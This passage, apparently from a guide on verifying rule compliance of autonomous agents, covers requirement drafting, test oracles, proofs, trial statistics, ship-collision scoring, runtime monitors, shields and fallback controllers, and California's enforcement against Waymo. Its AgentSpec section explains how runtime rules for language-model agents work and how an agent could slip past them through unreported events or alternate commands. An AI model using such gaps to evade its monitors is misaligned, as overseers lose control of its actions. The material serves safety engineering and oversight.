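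The same breakdown requires the agent to be 100% certain about crossing traffic before it moves off again, based on a car detector that is 99.999% reliable. No software can get certainty from that input, so the drafter should replace 100% with a rate that testers can check.

Tate and colleagues also list what could vary between tests: lighting, damage to signs, the behaviour of other drivers, and the differences between drivers in Rome and Columbus. Checking one duty therefore takes dozens of tests. Parts that pass separately may also fail together. In their example, a delivery drone has an approved positioning system and an approved route planner that avoids trees and wires, but it could still hit a moving car because neither approval covered moving obstacles.

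### Requirements that testers cannot use

Even careful testers will produce bad tests from a badly written requirement. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook tells testers that requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable, but those for autonomous behaviour often are not. It lists the usual faults, several of which the truck can illustrate.

| Fault | Requirement | What happens in testing |
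|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Obey traffic laws" | Testers have to choose the laws themselves |
| Too narrow | "Stop at the stop signs on the map" | A truck that ignores a new sign passes |
| Incomplete | "Stop at stop signs" | A truck that never moves off again passes |
| Inconsistent | "Stop at every stop sign" and "never delay the vehicle behind" | With a car close behind, the truck fails whatever it does |
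| Subjective | "Stop smoothly" | Two testers may reach different verdicts |

The guidebook advises drafters to write down the assumptions they would leave unstated for a human reader and to list the decisions assigned to the system. It also advises them to ask for the minimum capability needed, use measurable goals where possible, and check the requirements for conflicts before anyone builds the system.

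According to the guidebook, narrowing the operating conditions may not produce adequate requirements. If a drafter restricts the truck to dry roads in daylight to avoid these difficulties, rain can still start halfway through a journey, and the truck then needs a rule for leaving the conditions it was built for.

According to the guidebook itself, its approach takes more work at the start, needs specialists, and may not suit goals that are hard to quantify. The extra work is probably worthwhile for stop signs, because a missing definition would otherwise come up in every test. For goals such as considerate driving, a precise requirement may specify the wrong thing.

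### Scoring behaviour with normative oracles

Once the requirements are usable, testers need a procedure for applying them to a trace. Tate and colleagues call this procedure a normative oracle and compare its parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. For the stop sign, the answer key is the formula with its definitions of *stopped* and *cross*, the grader is a program that reads the trace, and the score is a pass or a fail.

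An oracle does not have to specify the best action. Testers can easily recognise that a vehicle got stuck, even though choosing a good path across rough ground may be difficult. So they can often judge a machine that does something they could not have planned themselves.

The lowest-level oracles check details of the design, such as whether the voltage on a circuit stays within bounds, and the engineers who built the circuit know what to expect. Higher up, oracles check results that matter whatever the design, such as obeying traffic laws and avoiding accidents. Legislators have already written down much of what is expected at the highest level, although drafters still have to make it precise.

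What Tate and colleagues call "good driving" lies in between, and it is the hardest level to write. They ask, for example, whether a car makes too many left turns at busy times of day. No single left turn is wrong, so a program has to compare the whole route with others the car could have taken, rather than check one moment or one junction. The design documents don't help either, because the car may be working exactly as designed and the design itself may be wrong.

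Hesitation at a stop sign is also hard to define, although it looks easier. Under a rule such as "move off within 4 seconds once there is a 7-second gap in the traffic", a car that waits because a cyclist is wobbling nearby would fail. After adding an exception for cyclists, the tester would need others for children, dogs and emergency vehicles. At some point, asking experienced drivers to score the recordings makes more sense, although they will sometimes disagree. Tate and colleagues expect this level to provide the most useful evidence despite the difficulty.

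When developers build an oracle into the product, it needs an oracle of its own. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. A check for misaligned data packets became part of the routine that handled them, but nobody set a standard for that routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

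### What a proof covers

An oracle checks only the traces that testers give it. Engineers can sometimes go further and prove that no possible trace breaks the rule, at least in a mathematical model of the system.

One method is model checking, in which a program explores every state that the model can reach. Suppose the truck's software records when the truck has stopped, and lets it cross the line once there is such a record and the way is clear. A small model needs only a few facts:

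- whether the truck is in a queue, at the line or past it
- whether it is moving
- whether the software has recorded a stop
- whether there is a vehicle in front
- whether the way is clear

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The model checker follows every possible sequence of steps and finds one that breaks the rule:

1. The truck stops behind a car that is waiting at the line, and the software records a stop.
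2. The car drives off.
3. The way is clear, so the truck drives up to the line and crosses it without stopping there.

The engineer changes the software so that it records a stop only within 2 m of the line and deletes the record after each crossing. If the checker now finds no violation, it has proved that this model follows the rule. Road testers could have found the mistake only if they had put a car in front of the truck.

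Real software has far more states, and listing them one by one soon becomes impossible. Modern model checkers represent large groups of states together. Tate and colleagues cite work from 1992 on systems with 10²⁰ states.

Theorem proving uses logical deduction instead of a search. It suits quantities such as speed, which can take infinitely many values. For example, an engineer can prove that a truck travelling at any speed *v* will stop before the line if it starts braking at least *v*²/(2*b*) away and decelerates at *b* or more. Software checks each step of the proof. Writing such proofs takes experts a lot of time, although newer tools automate part of the work.

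Both methods prove something about the model, so the result holds for the real truck only if the model's assumptions do. Suppose a truck travelling at 10 m/s starts braking 14 m before the line. If it decelerates at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m and stops in time. If a wet road limits it to 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 m and stops 2.7 m past the line. A proof that assumes 4 m/s² is still correct about the model, but it doesn't apply to the truck on the wet road.

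Sensing is a larger gap in what engineers can prove. They can prove that the truck stops whenever its software has recorded a stop sign, but not that the software records every stop sign, because nobody has a formula for what a sign looks like in every light, at every angle and with every kind of damage. Developers instead train a neural network on example images. Researchers can prove some narrow facts about such networks, for instance that small changes to the pixels of a particular image will not change the network's answer. Such a proof gives little assurance that the network will recognise a faded sign behind a branch, and it must be redone whenever the network is retrained.

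A proof also depends on the formula stating the rule correctly. If the drafter left the ten-second limit out of the stop-sign rule, an engineer could prove that a car satisfies the formula even though it runs stop signs.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends proof as one part of the evidence, but warns that proof is expensive, becomes harder as systems grow, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Tate and colleagues write that full verification is often intractable even for small autonomous systems. Their plan for the truck therefore uses each method where it works best, with theorem proving for the route planner and laboratory tests for sign detection.

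### How many clean trials are enough

Trials with the real truck include its sensors, brakes and learned components, but they cover only a sample of situations. Even if the truck completes *n* trials without a violation, its true violation rate *p* could be above zero, and testers need to know how high it could be.

A truck with violation rate *p* completes *n* independent trials without a violation with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any rate for which this probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

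| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

To support the 99.999% figure for sign detection, testers would need about 300,000 signs without a miss. Fifty trucks that each pass 200 signs a day would pass that many in 30 days. None of those signs should come from the detector's training data.

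A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 trials would then support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 630. Testers can't repair the fault and drop the failed trial from the count, because the repaired software is a new version.

Perfect scores can therefore sound more impressive than they are. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports tests of a simulated ship that learned to steer by trial and error. The ship followed the collision regulations in all 100 episodes of each of three encounters: head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port. For each encounter, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3%. At that rate, a ship that had one such encounter a day could break the rules about 11 times a year. The episodes also varied only slightly, and according to the paper,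 the ship's compliance may not carry over to more complex situations.

The formula applies when the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same simulation 3,000 times with the same settings counts as one trial. If every trial takes place on a dry afternoon, the bound applies only to those conditions.

For a conditional rule, *n* must include only the trials in which the condition arose. Suppose the armed boat completes 3,000 runs without a violation but comes near a naval vessel in only 60 of them. The rule does not apply in the other 2,940 runs, so *n* is 60 and the bound is 5% per encounter.

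The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the rate per run in waters where ships are that rare. If the commander sends the boat into a busy strait where it meets a naval vessel on every run, the rate could be as high as 1 in 20.

One response is to approve an agent only for conditions in which it has a good record. Tate and colleagues describe a reconnaissance drone that has trouble with wind and obstacles. The authorities could first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or ground with obstacles but not both, and finally for general use. Maryland also licenses young drivers in stages, at first limiting when they can carry passengers and drive at night.

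The guidebook also tells programmes to write down, before they deploy the system, how much risk they will accept. This is best done before testing starts, because a team that has just completed 3,000 clean trials will be tempted to decide that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is good enough.

Strictly speaking, these counts restart from zero with each software update, which makes them laborious to build up. The guidebook suggests isolating safety-critical code, so that a change elsewhere needs only limited testing. This can save a lot of work, but the team has to know which code is critical. In Waymo's school-bus case, the critical code included the prediction software.

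### Searching for violations

Random trials are a slow way to find rare failures. Testers can instead search for them in simulation, if they measure the margin by which the agent kept or broke each rule. For a speed limit, the margin is the smallest value of the limit minus the car's speed during the trip, and a negative margin is a violation. In a 50 km/h zone, a car that reaches 48 km/h has a margin of 2 km/h, and one that reaches 53 km/h has a margin of −3 km/h.

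The earlier arming rule illustrates how the search works. The boat begins to disarm when its measured distance to a naval vessel falls to 2,250 m, and disarming takes 5 seconds. The margin is the true distance at which the weapons become safe, minus 2,000 m. If the reading is too high by *e* metres and the vessels are closing at *w* m/s, the margin is 250 − *e* − 5*w* metres.

| Run | Closing speed (m/s) | Reading too high by (m) | Margin (m) | Verdict |
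|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 200 | Kept |
| 2 | 15 | 50 | 125 | Kept |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 50 | Kept |
| 4 | 20 | 140 | 10 | Kept |
| 5 | 24 | 140 | −10 | Broken |

The program uses the margins to guide its search, because the first four verdicts are the same. Faster approaches and larger errors reduce the margin. The program keeps each change that reduces it and tries another, until it finds a violation or runs out of time. The violation here is realistic, since two vessels heading towards each other, each at 23 knots, have a closing speed of about 24 m/s.

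The program has no simple formula for the margin, so it must run the simulation to calculate it. It may also get stuck at a point where every small change raises the margin, even though a larger change would expose a violation. Restarting from several random points helps. For a conditional rule, the margin can include how close the condition came to arising, so that the search first moves a ship towards the boat and then looks for a violation. The guidebook refers testers to a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating adversarial tests for driverless cars in simulation.

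A search that finds no violations does not prove that there are none, and the 3/*n* bound does not apply because the program chose the trials deliberately rather than at random. Finding ten violations also does not show how common they are. To estimate that, Tate and colleagues suggest methods such as importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference.

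Suppose fog affects 1% of trips. A tester simulates 1,000 trips in fog and 1,000 in clear weather, and finds five violations, all in fog. The violation rate in fog is about 0.5%, so the overall rate is about 0.5% of 1%, or 1 in 20,000 trips. An ordinary sample of 2,000 trips would have included about 20 in fog and probably no violations. Any error in the estimate of how often fog occurs carries over to the overall rate.

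### Grading ships on the collision regulations

A margin in metres works for checking the arming rule, but good conduct at sea has many aspects. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions, which found that breaches of the collision regulations (COLREGs) were the largest contributing factor. Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov say that testers must objectively evaluate conduct against subjective rules, and find this even harder when several vessels meet.

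Experts used to stand on the bridge of an uncrewed vessel and grade its manoeuvres by hand. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works for the US Navy, they did not always agree; some captains, for example, wanted a turn of 25 degrees and others 30. The laboratory interviewed such experts and turned their criteria into scoring software. Several Navy programmes have used it, including those for the uncrewed ships Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk.

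In *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, Heistand and Payne (2025) present a scoring rubric. They mention 12 criteria in the text, but their table and formula contain ten. Each criterion gives a score from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the other vessel | Staying outside the required distance | 3 |
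| Distance when crossing the other vessel's bow | At least as far as that vessel travels in 6 minutes | 2 |
| First change of course | 30 degrees or more | 1 |
| First change of speed | 5 knots or more | 1 |
| Number of course changes | Few changes, with no marks for ten | 1 |
| Number of speed changes | Few changes, with no marks for ten | 1 |
| Course indecision | Little time spent switching between courses | 1 |
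| Speed indecision | Little time spent switching between speeds | 1 |
| Distance travelled | Close to the straight-line distance | 1 |
| Time taken | Close to the expected time | 1 |

The program multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and divides by 13. If the score for closest distance, bow crossing or time is zero, the whole run gets zero.

Heistand and Payne give two simulated examples in which a vessel controlled by simple if-then rules has to give way. In the first, it turns back and forth and changes speed several times before passing behind the other vessel, and scores 0.74. In the second, it makes one obvious turn, keeps its speed and scores 0.99. Engineers can use the individual scores to see what to repair, which they could not do with only a "fail".

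Both vessels came closer than the required 2 nautical miles, at 1.89 and 1.97. A pass-or-fail test of that distance would have failed both, but the rubric deducts very little, even for a much closer pass. A vessel that came within 0.2 nautical miles and did everything else perfectly would score (10 + 3 × 0.1) / 13 ≈ 0.79, which is more than the hesitant vessel scored for staying 1.89 nautical miles away. If a rulebook ranked the distance rule above the others, following the others perfectly could not make up for such a close pass.

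Another problem is that the printed formula gives a vessel that keeps its speed no marks on the speed-change criterion, so its total cannot exceed 12/13, or 0.92. The vessel that scored 0.99 kept its speed, so the program presumably treats such cases differently from the formula. This matters most for a stand-on vessel, because it has a duty to hold its course and speed, and the rubric, taken literally, would deduct marks for both.

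The rubric also leaves out a good deal:

- safe speed, which it assumes the vessel has already chosen
- emergencies in which both vessels must act to avoid a collision
- encounters with several vessels
- fixed hazards
- lights, sound signals and radio contact with other ships

Heistand and Payne present the scoring as a way to compare versions of the software, and leave the choice of a pass mark to later research. One option is to require the software to do as well as a competent mariner. Johns Hopkins APL has begun to compare its scores with the marks that Navy instructors give officers in training. It also plans to show the instructors replays of vessels' tracks without telling them which vessels were uncrewed. The laboratory reports some correlation in the early results but considers it too soon to draw conclusions, and is revising parts of the program where the scores and the instructors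 disagree.

### Grades or verdicts

Pass-or-fail scoring works well when the test leaves little room for dispute. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes head-on and crossing encounters designed so that a ship's compliance is easy to classify as success or failure. The results can be used directly in the 3/*n* bound, and a good score on one rule can't hide a violation of another. But pass-or-fail scoring treats a vessel that comes 10 m closer than allowed the same as one that causes a collision, and it doesn't show engineers when a new version complies by a smaller margin than the last.

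Grades preserve this information, which a search for violations depends on. Averaging the grades for different rules causes a problem, because the weights then determine how much danger a tidy manoeuvre can offset. Woerner et al. avoid part of the problem by scoring safety and compliance with the regulations separately.

Testers can use both kinds of score if they first give a verdict on each binding rule and keep the grades for comparing versions. The vessel that passed at a distance of 370 m would then fail the distance rule, and engineers could see from its score of 0.79 that most of its other manoeuvring was sound.

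## Watching and enforcing the rules in operation

Tests and proofs end before an agent goes into use, but the agent may keep changing afterwards. Costantini argues that checking in advance is not enough for agents that learn, or for groups that other agents can join and leave, because nobody can predict all the events they will meet. Developers can therefore add a monitor, which is software that reads the trace as it grows and reports each rule as "kept", "broken" or "not yet known".

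### One monitor, second by second

An earlier example required a boat that can no longer move to have its weapons disarmed within 5 seconds, or □(*stuck* → ◇≤5 *disarmed*). To check this, a monitor has to remember only the time at which its current clock started. At each reading it takes three steps:

1. If the weapons are disarmed, it clears the clock.
2. If the boat is stuck with its weapons armed and no clock is running, it starts one.
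3. If the clock reaches 5 seconds and the weapons are still armed, it reports a violation.

Suppose the engine fails at second 1 in two runs. The weapons are disarmed in time in run A but one second late in run B.

| Second | Stuck? | Seconds to deadline | Weapons in run A | Verdict on run A | Weapons in run B | Verdict on run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | – | Armed | No duty yet | Armed | No duty yet |
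| 1 | Yes | 5 | Armed | Not yet known | Armed | Not yet known |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | Armed | Not yet known | Armed | Not yet known |
| 3 | Yes | 3 | Armed | Not yet known | Armed | Not yet known |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | Disarmed | Kept | Armed | Not yet known |
| 5 | Yes | 1 | Disarmed | Kept | Armed | Not yet known |
| 6 | Yes | 0 | Disarmed | Kept | Armed | Broken |
| 7 | Yes | – | Disarmed | Kept | Disarmed | Broken |

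These verdicts concern one breakdown, but the rule begins with "always", so the monitor cannot report that the boat has kept it for the whole mission until the mission ends. A verdict of "broken" is final as soon as the monitor reports it.

Running the monitor also exposes a loophole in the formula. If the boat in run A re-arms at second 8 while it is still stuck, a new 5-second clock starts. A boat that disarmed for a moment every few seconds would never break the rule. The drafter can close the loophole by using "until", as in the rule about naval vessels.

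A verdict at second 6 comes too late to help. If disarming takes 3 seconds, the boat has to start by second 3, and a monitor that accounts for the disarming time can raise a warning then.

Costantini describes monitors built from trace expressions, which define the events an agent may take part in from each state. In most experiments, checking time grew only in proportion to the length of the trace, so a long mission need not overload the monitor. She also quotes the view that the biggest bottleneck in using the technique is specifying what to monitor.

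### Blocking an action and starting one

An enforcer blocks or replaces an action that would break a rule. Enforcement is easiest when the agent can comply by not doing something. For example, an enforcer placed between a boat's software and its weapon can discard the command to arm when the boat is near a naval vessel, much as the ethical governor blocks a drone's attack.

An enforcer cannot disarm an armed weapon just by discarding commands. To enforce a requirement, it needs a safe action that it can carry out itself, and it has to start that action in time. If the weapon must be disarmed within 5 seconds and disarming takes 3, the enforcer can give the boat's own software 2 seconds to respond before taking over. If disarming took 6 seconds, no enforcer could meet the deadline, and the drafter would have to change the deadline or the weapon.

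| Rule | Kind | When a monitor can report a violation | What an enforcer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | Required | At the first reading above the limit | Limit the throttle, and brake before a lower limit begins |
| Never hit a pedestrian | Prohibited | At the impact | Brake or steer before the impact |
| Once stuck, disarm within 5 seconds | Conditionally required | When the 5 seconds run out | Start disarming within 2 seconds |
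| Do not arm near a naval vessel | Conditionally prohibited | At the first reading that shows the boat arming there | Block the command |

The pedestrian rule is a prohibition, but the enforcer has to brake the car, because a car that is already moving will still hit the pedestrian if only the accelerator is blocked. The enforcer therefore needs as much warning as it would to enforce a requirement.

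### Shields

A shield is an enforcer that allows an action only if the agent will still be able to keep the rule afterwards. Researchers often use shields with agents that learn by trial and error, because such agents may try anything while learning.

Suppose a car is 25 m from the stop line at a red light and travelling towards it at 10 m/s. It can brake at 4 m/s² and chooses a new action every second. The shield calculates where each action would leave the car.

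| Action for the next second | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 14 m | 12 m/s | 18 m | Block |
| Keep the same speed | 15 m | 10 m/s | 12.5 m | Allow |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 17 m | 6 m/s | 4.5 m | Allow |

None of these actions would take the car over the line within the next second, so an enforcer that checked only one second ahead would allow all three. But if the car accelerated, it could no longer stop before the line, so the shield blocks that action. The car's own software can then choose the smoother or quicker of the other two.

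Like a proof, a shield depends on its assumption about braking. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs all 25 m to stop, but the shield would still let the car keep its speed for another second.

### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance is a broader arrangement in which a monitor watches a complex system and can hand control to a simpler one. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to guide the system to a fail-safe condition. A deterministic wrapper always responds to the same inputs in the same way.

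For a car, the complex system might be a neural network that plans the route through traffic, and the backup might be a short program that brakes and steers to the side of the road. Engineers cannot prove much about the network, but they may be able to prove that the monitor switches to the backup in time and that the backup then stops the car safely. That proof would still hold if the network made a mistake or received an update.

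The guidebook recommends the method mainly for testing. Testers can try riskier manoeuvres when a backup is ready to recover the vehicle, and they can reuse the wrapper with any software that fits its interface. The wrapper can also verify commands and counter corrupted code, and its records can support certification. Like the submarine's sidecar container, a wrapper may rely on the same faulty sensor as the main software, so the guidebook is too optimistic in claiming that testers can explore complex behaviour "without the risk of catastrophic failures".

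The guidebook pays more attention to the drawbacks of runtime assurance, which adds complexity, uses computing power and must itself be verified. The hardest part may be defining the boundary at which the backup should take over. For a car approaching a red light, the boundary depends at least on speed, distance, road surface, gradient and the weight of the load, and the monitor has to evaluate it continuously as the car moves. The boundary must be early enough to leave the backup room to stop, but setting it too early interrupts trips that would have ended safely.

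The guidebook also suggests that developers may use machine learning to detect anomalies. This could catch faults that nobody anticipated, but it adds a hard-to-verify component to the part that engineers wanted to keep simple. A team could let a learned detector trigger the backup early and still rely on a fixed boundary as the final safeguard.

### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

Even a very accurate monitor can raise many false alarms. Suppose it takes ten readings a second and wrongly reports danger in one reading per million. One car would have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would have about 1,080 a day.

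If the errors were independent, requiring two alarming readings in a row would cut this to about one false alarm in two and a half years. The delay would be only a tenth of a second, or 2 m of travel at 20 m/s. But real errors, such as those caused by a reflection or a mistake in the map, often last for many readings.

A false alarm matters most when the response to it is dangerous. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the crash of a Pony.AI test car in October 2021. A diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Shutting down was a bad fallback because it left nothing steering the moving car.

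Stopping is usually better, but where the car stops matters. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waiting at a dead traffic light keeps a car from driving into anyone, but hundreds of waiting cars can block a city's streets. Anyone who learns what makes a car stop can also exploit it. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

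Moving out of the way can be worse than staying stopped. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise later said the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had moved the car to get it out of traffic. Pulling over may be right after a minor scrape, so the fallback needs its own conditions, including a ban on moving while someone may be under the car.

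The Assembly's paper describes new Californian regulations that should produce better evidence about these problems. Companies must report each time a driverless car stops in an active lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. The report must include how long the car was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. While they are still testing, companies must also report hard braking on faster roads and what the car detected before it braked. A regulator could use the braking reports to estimate how often cars brake unnecessarily. Needless braking is itself dangerous, since rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022.

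### AgentSpec: rules for agents built on language models

Some agents use a large language model to choose actions such as running code, sending money or moving a robot arm. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules that software enforces while such an agent is working. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In their example, a user wants the agent to ask before it sends money to anyone outside the family:

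| Part | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event, such as a proposed action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task | The agent is about to make a transfer |
| Check | One or more conditions, all of which must be true | The recipient is not a family member |
| Response | Stop, ask the user, carry out a set action, or have the language model reconsider | Ask the user |

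This amounts to a conditional prohibition on making the transfer without the user's approval. The software intercepts the agent before it acts, so it can prevent violations as well as record them. It can also enforce a requirement, such as slowing down when rain starts, by carrying out a preset action in response.

Wang and colleagues tried the language on three kinds of agent. They wrote one set of rules by hand and had o1, an OpenAI language model, write another.

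| Agent | Test set | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Robot | 250 hazardous tasks, plus safe ones | Stopped every hazardous task | Caught 70.96% of hazards |
| Driverless car in Apollo, a driving-software system | 8 scenarios in which the car had broken a rule | No violations | Prevented violations in 5 |

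Wang and colleagues state that their rules caught over 90% of risky code, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79%. The higher figure appears to leave out 58 programs in two categories where the agent had not written the faulty code, which is fair because there was nothing to catch. The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about 17% of the alarms were false.

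The safety checks modestly reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in every 13 safe tasks it could previously do. They added negligible delay, not counting any time spent waiting for the user or the language model to answer. Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds.

The driving result is much weaker evidence than "100% compliance" suggests, because it comes from only eight scenarios and the rules were adapted for violations that the researchers already knew about. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, eight without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of about 31%. One rule changes the car's following distance when another vehicle is less than 10 m ahead. At 10 m/s, the safe-distance formula given earlier requires 14 m, so under the formula's assumptions the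 rule would act too late.

The rules written by o1 failed in several ways. Its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Its rule against speeding in fog or rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane. Its collision rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 m, which could cause a crash from behind. Newer models would probably write better rules, but someone still has to test them on cases where the agent should act as well as cases where it should not.

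Rules can also respond only to events that the software reports to them, however well they are drafted. One of the robot's rules runs when the robot is about to pour, and stops it unless the target is something that is allowed to get wet. If the robot instead dropped a full mug onto a laptop, the laptop would get wet, but the rule would not run because the event would be "drop". Similarly, a rule that searches a program for one command that deletes files will miss a program that deletes them another way.

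Rules about outcomes are harder to evade than rules about particular actions. The rule "Keep the laptop dry" covers pouring water on the laptop, dropping it in water and leaving it under a leaking ceiling. But to enforce the rule, the software must predict which actions will get the laptop wet, and that prediction can be wrong.

### Checking the record afterwards

An enforcer will miss some violations, so investigators also need a log to reconstruct what happened. A useful log contains the agent's actions, the readings it acted on, the verdict on each rule, any intervention by an enforcer, and the software version. An object that the agent never detected will not appear in the log, so if a car passes a school bus without recognising it, an investigator may need raw video or a witness.

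Until 2026, police in California had no suitable way to record a moving violation by a driverless car. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. As the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains, state law required officers to issue a citation for a moving violation to a licensed person, and nobody was in the driver's seat.

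A state law known as AB 1777 created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to fill this gap. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final regulations on 28 April. The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants companies their permits. Its instructions to them, California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), took effect on 1 July and set out the procedure:

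1. An officer who sees an alleged traffic violation leaves a notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene, or sends it to the company.
2. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.
3. The DMV reviews the incident.

The DMV can ask for video, the car's speed and acceleration, its braking and steering commands, and its distance from anything in its path. With this data and a record of the road markings, an investigator could check the stop-sign rule almost exactly as a tester would. The investigator would also need the software's record of what it detected and decided to find out why the car failed to stop.

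The procedure relies heavily on the company to forward notices. As the California State Assembly points out, police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may never learn of a notice that the company fails to forward. The company risks its permit if it misses the forwarding deadline, but the notice itself carries no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

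Waymo does have to pay parking tickets. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 more by 19 July 2026. When a Waymo car runs a red light, however, the company gets a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine. Neither the DMV nor the press seems to have publicised such a notice so far, so it is too early to tell how the DMV will use them.

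### Who answers for a breach

A DMV spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". This makes sense for a driverless car, because only the manufacturer can change the software, and one correction can reach every car in the fleet. The notice leaves the courts to decide who pays for an injury and whether anyone committed a crime. When a person must supervise the car, as with Tesla's FSD, the driver is still responsible for traffic violations.

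The DMV can also take stronger action than issuing a notice. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. It can now reduce the number of cars, limit where and when they drive, or require a person on board.

In November 2026 the DMV used these powers against Waymo. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers blocked its path with their own vehicles, doing what an enforcer on board the car should have done. The highway patrol had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, and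 Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* notes that no citation was reported.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest construction zone incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo had made after similar incidents in May. The cars may still use surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), and Waymo has also suspended freeway service in other states.

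The ban enforces the rule about freeway construction zones by keeping Waymo's driverless cars from encountering them. This protects road workers immediately, but while the ban lasts, the cars comply only because the rule never applies to them. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and those tests could provide the evidence if the company reports how many closed zones the cars encountered and how often a specialist had to take over.
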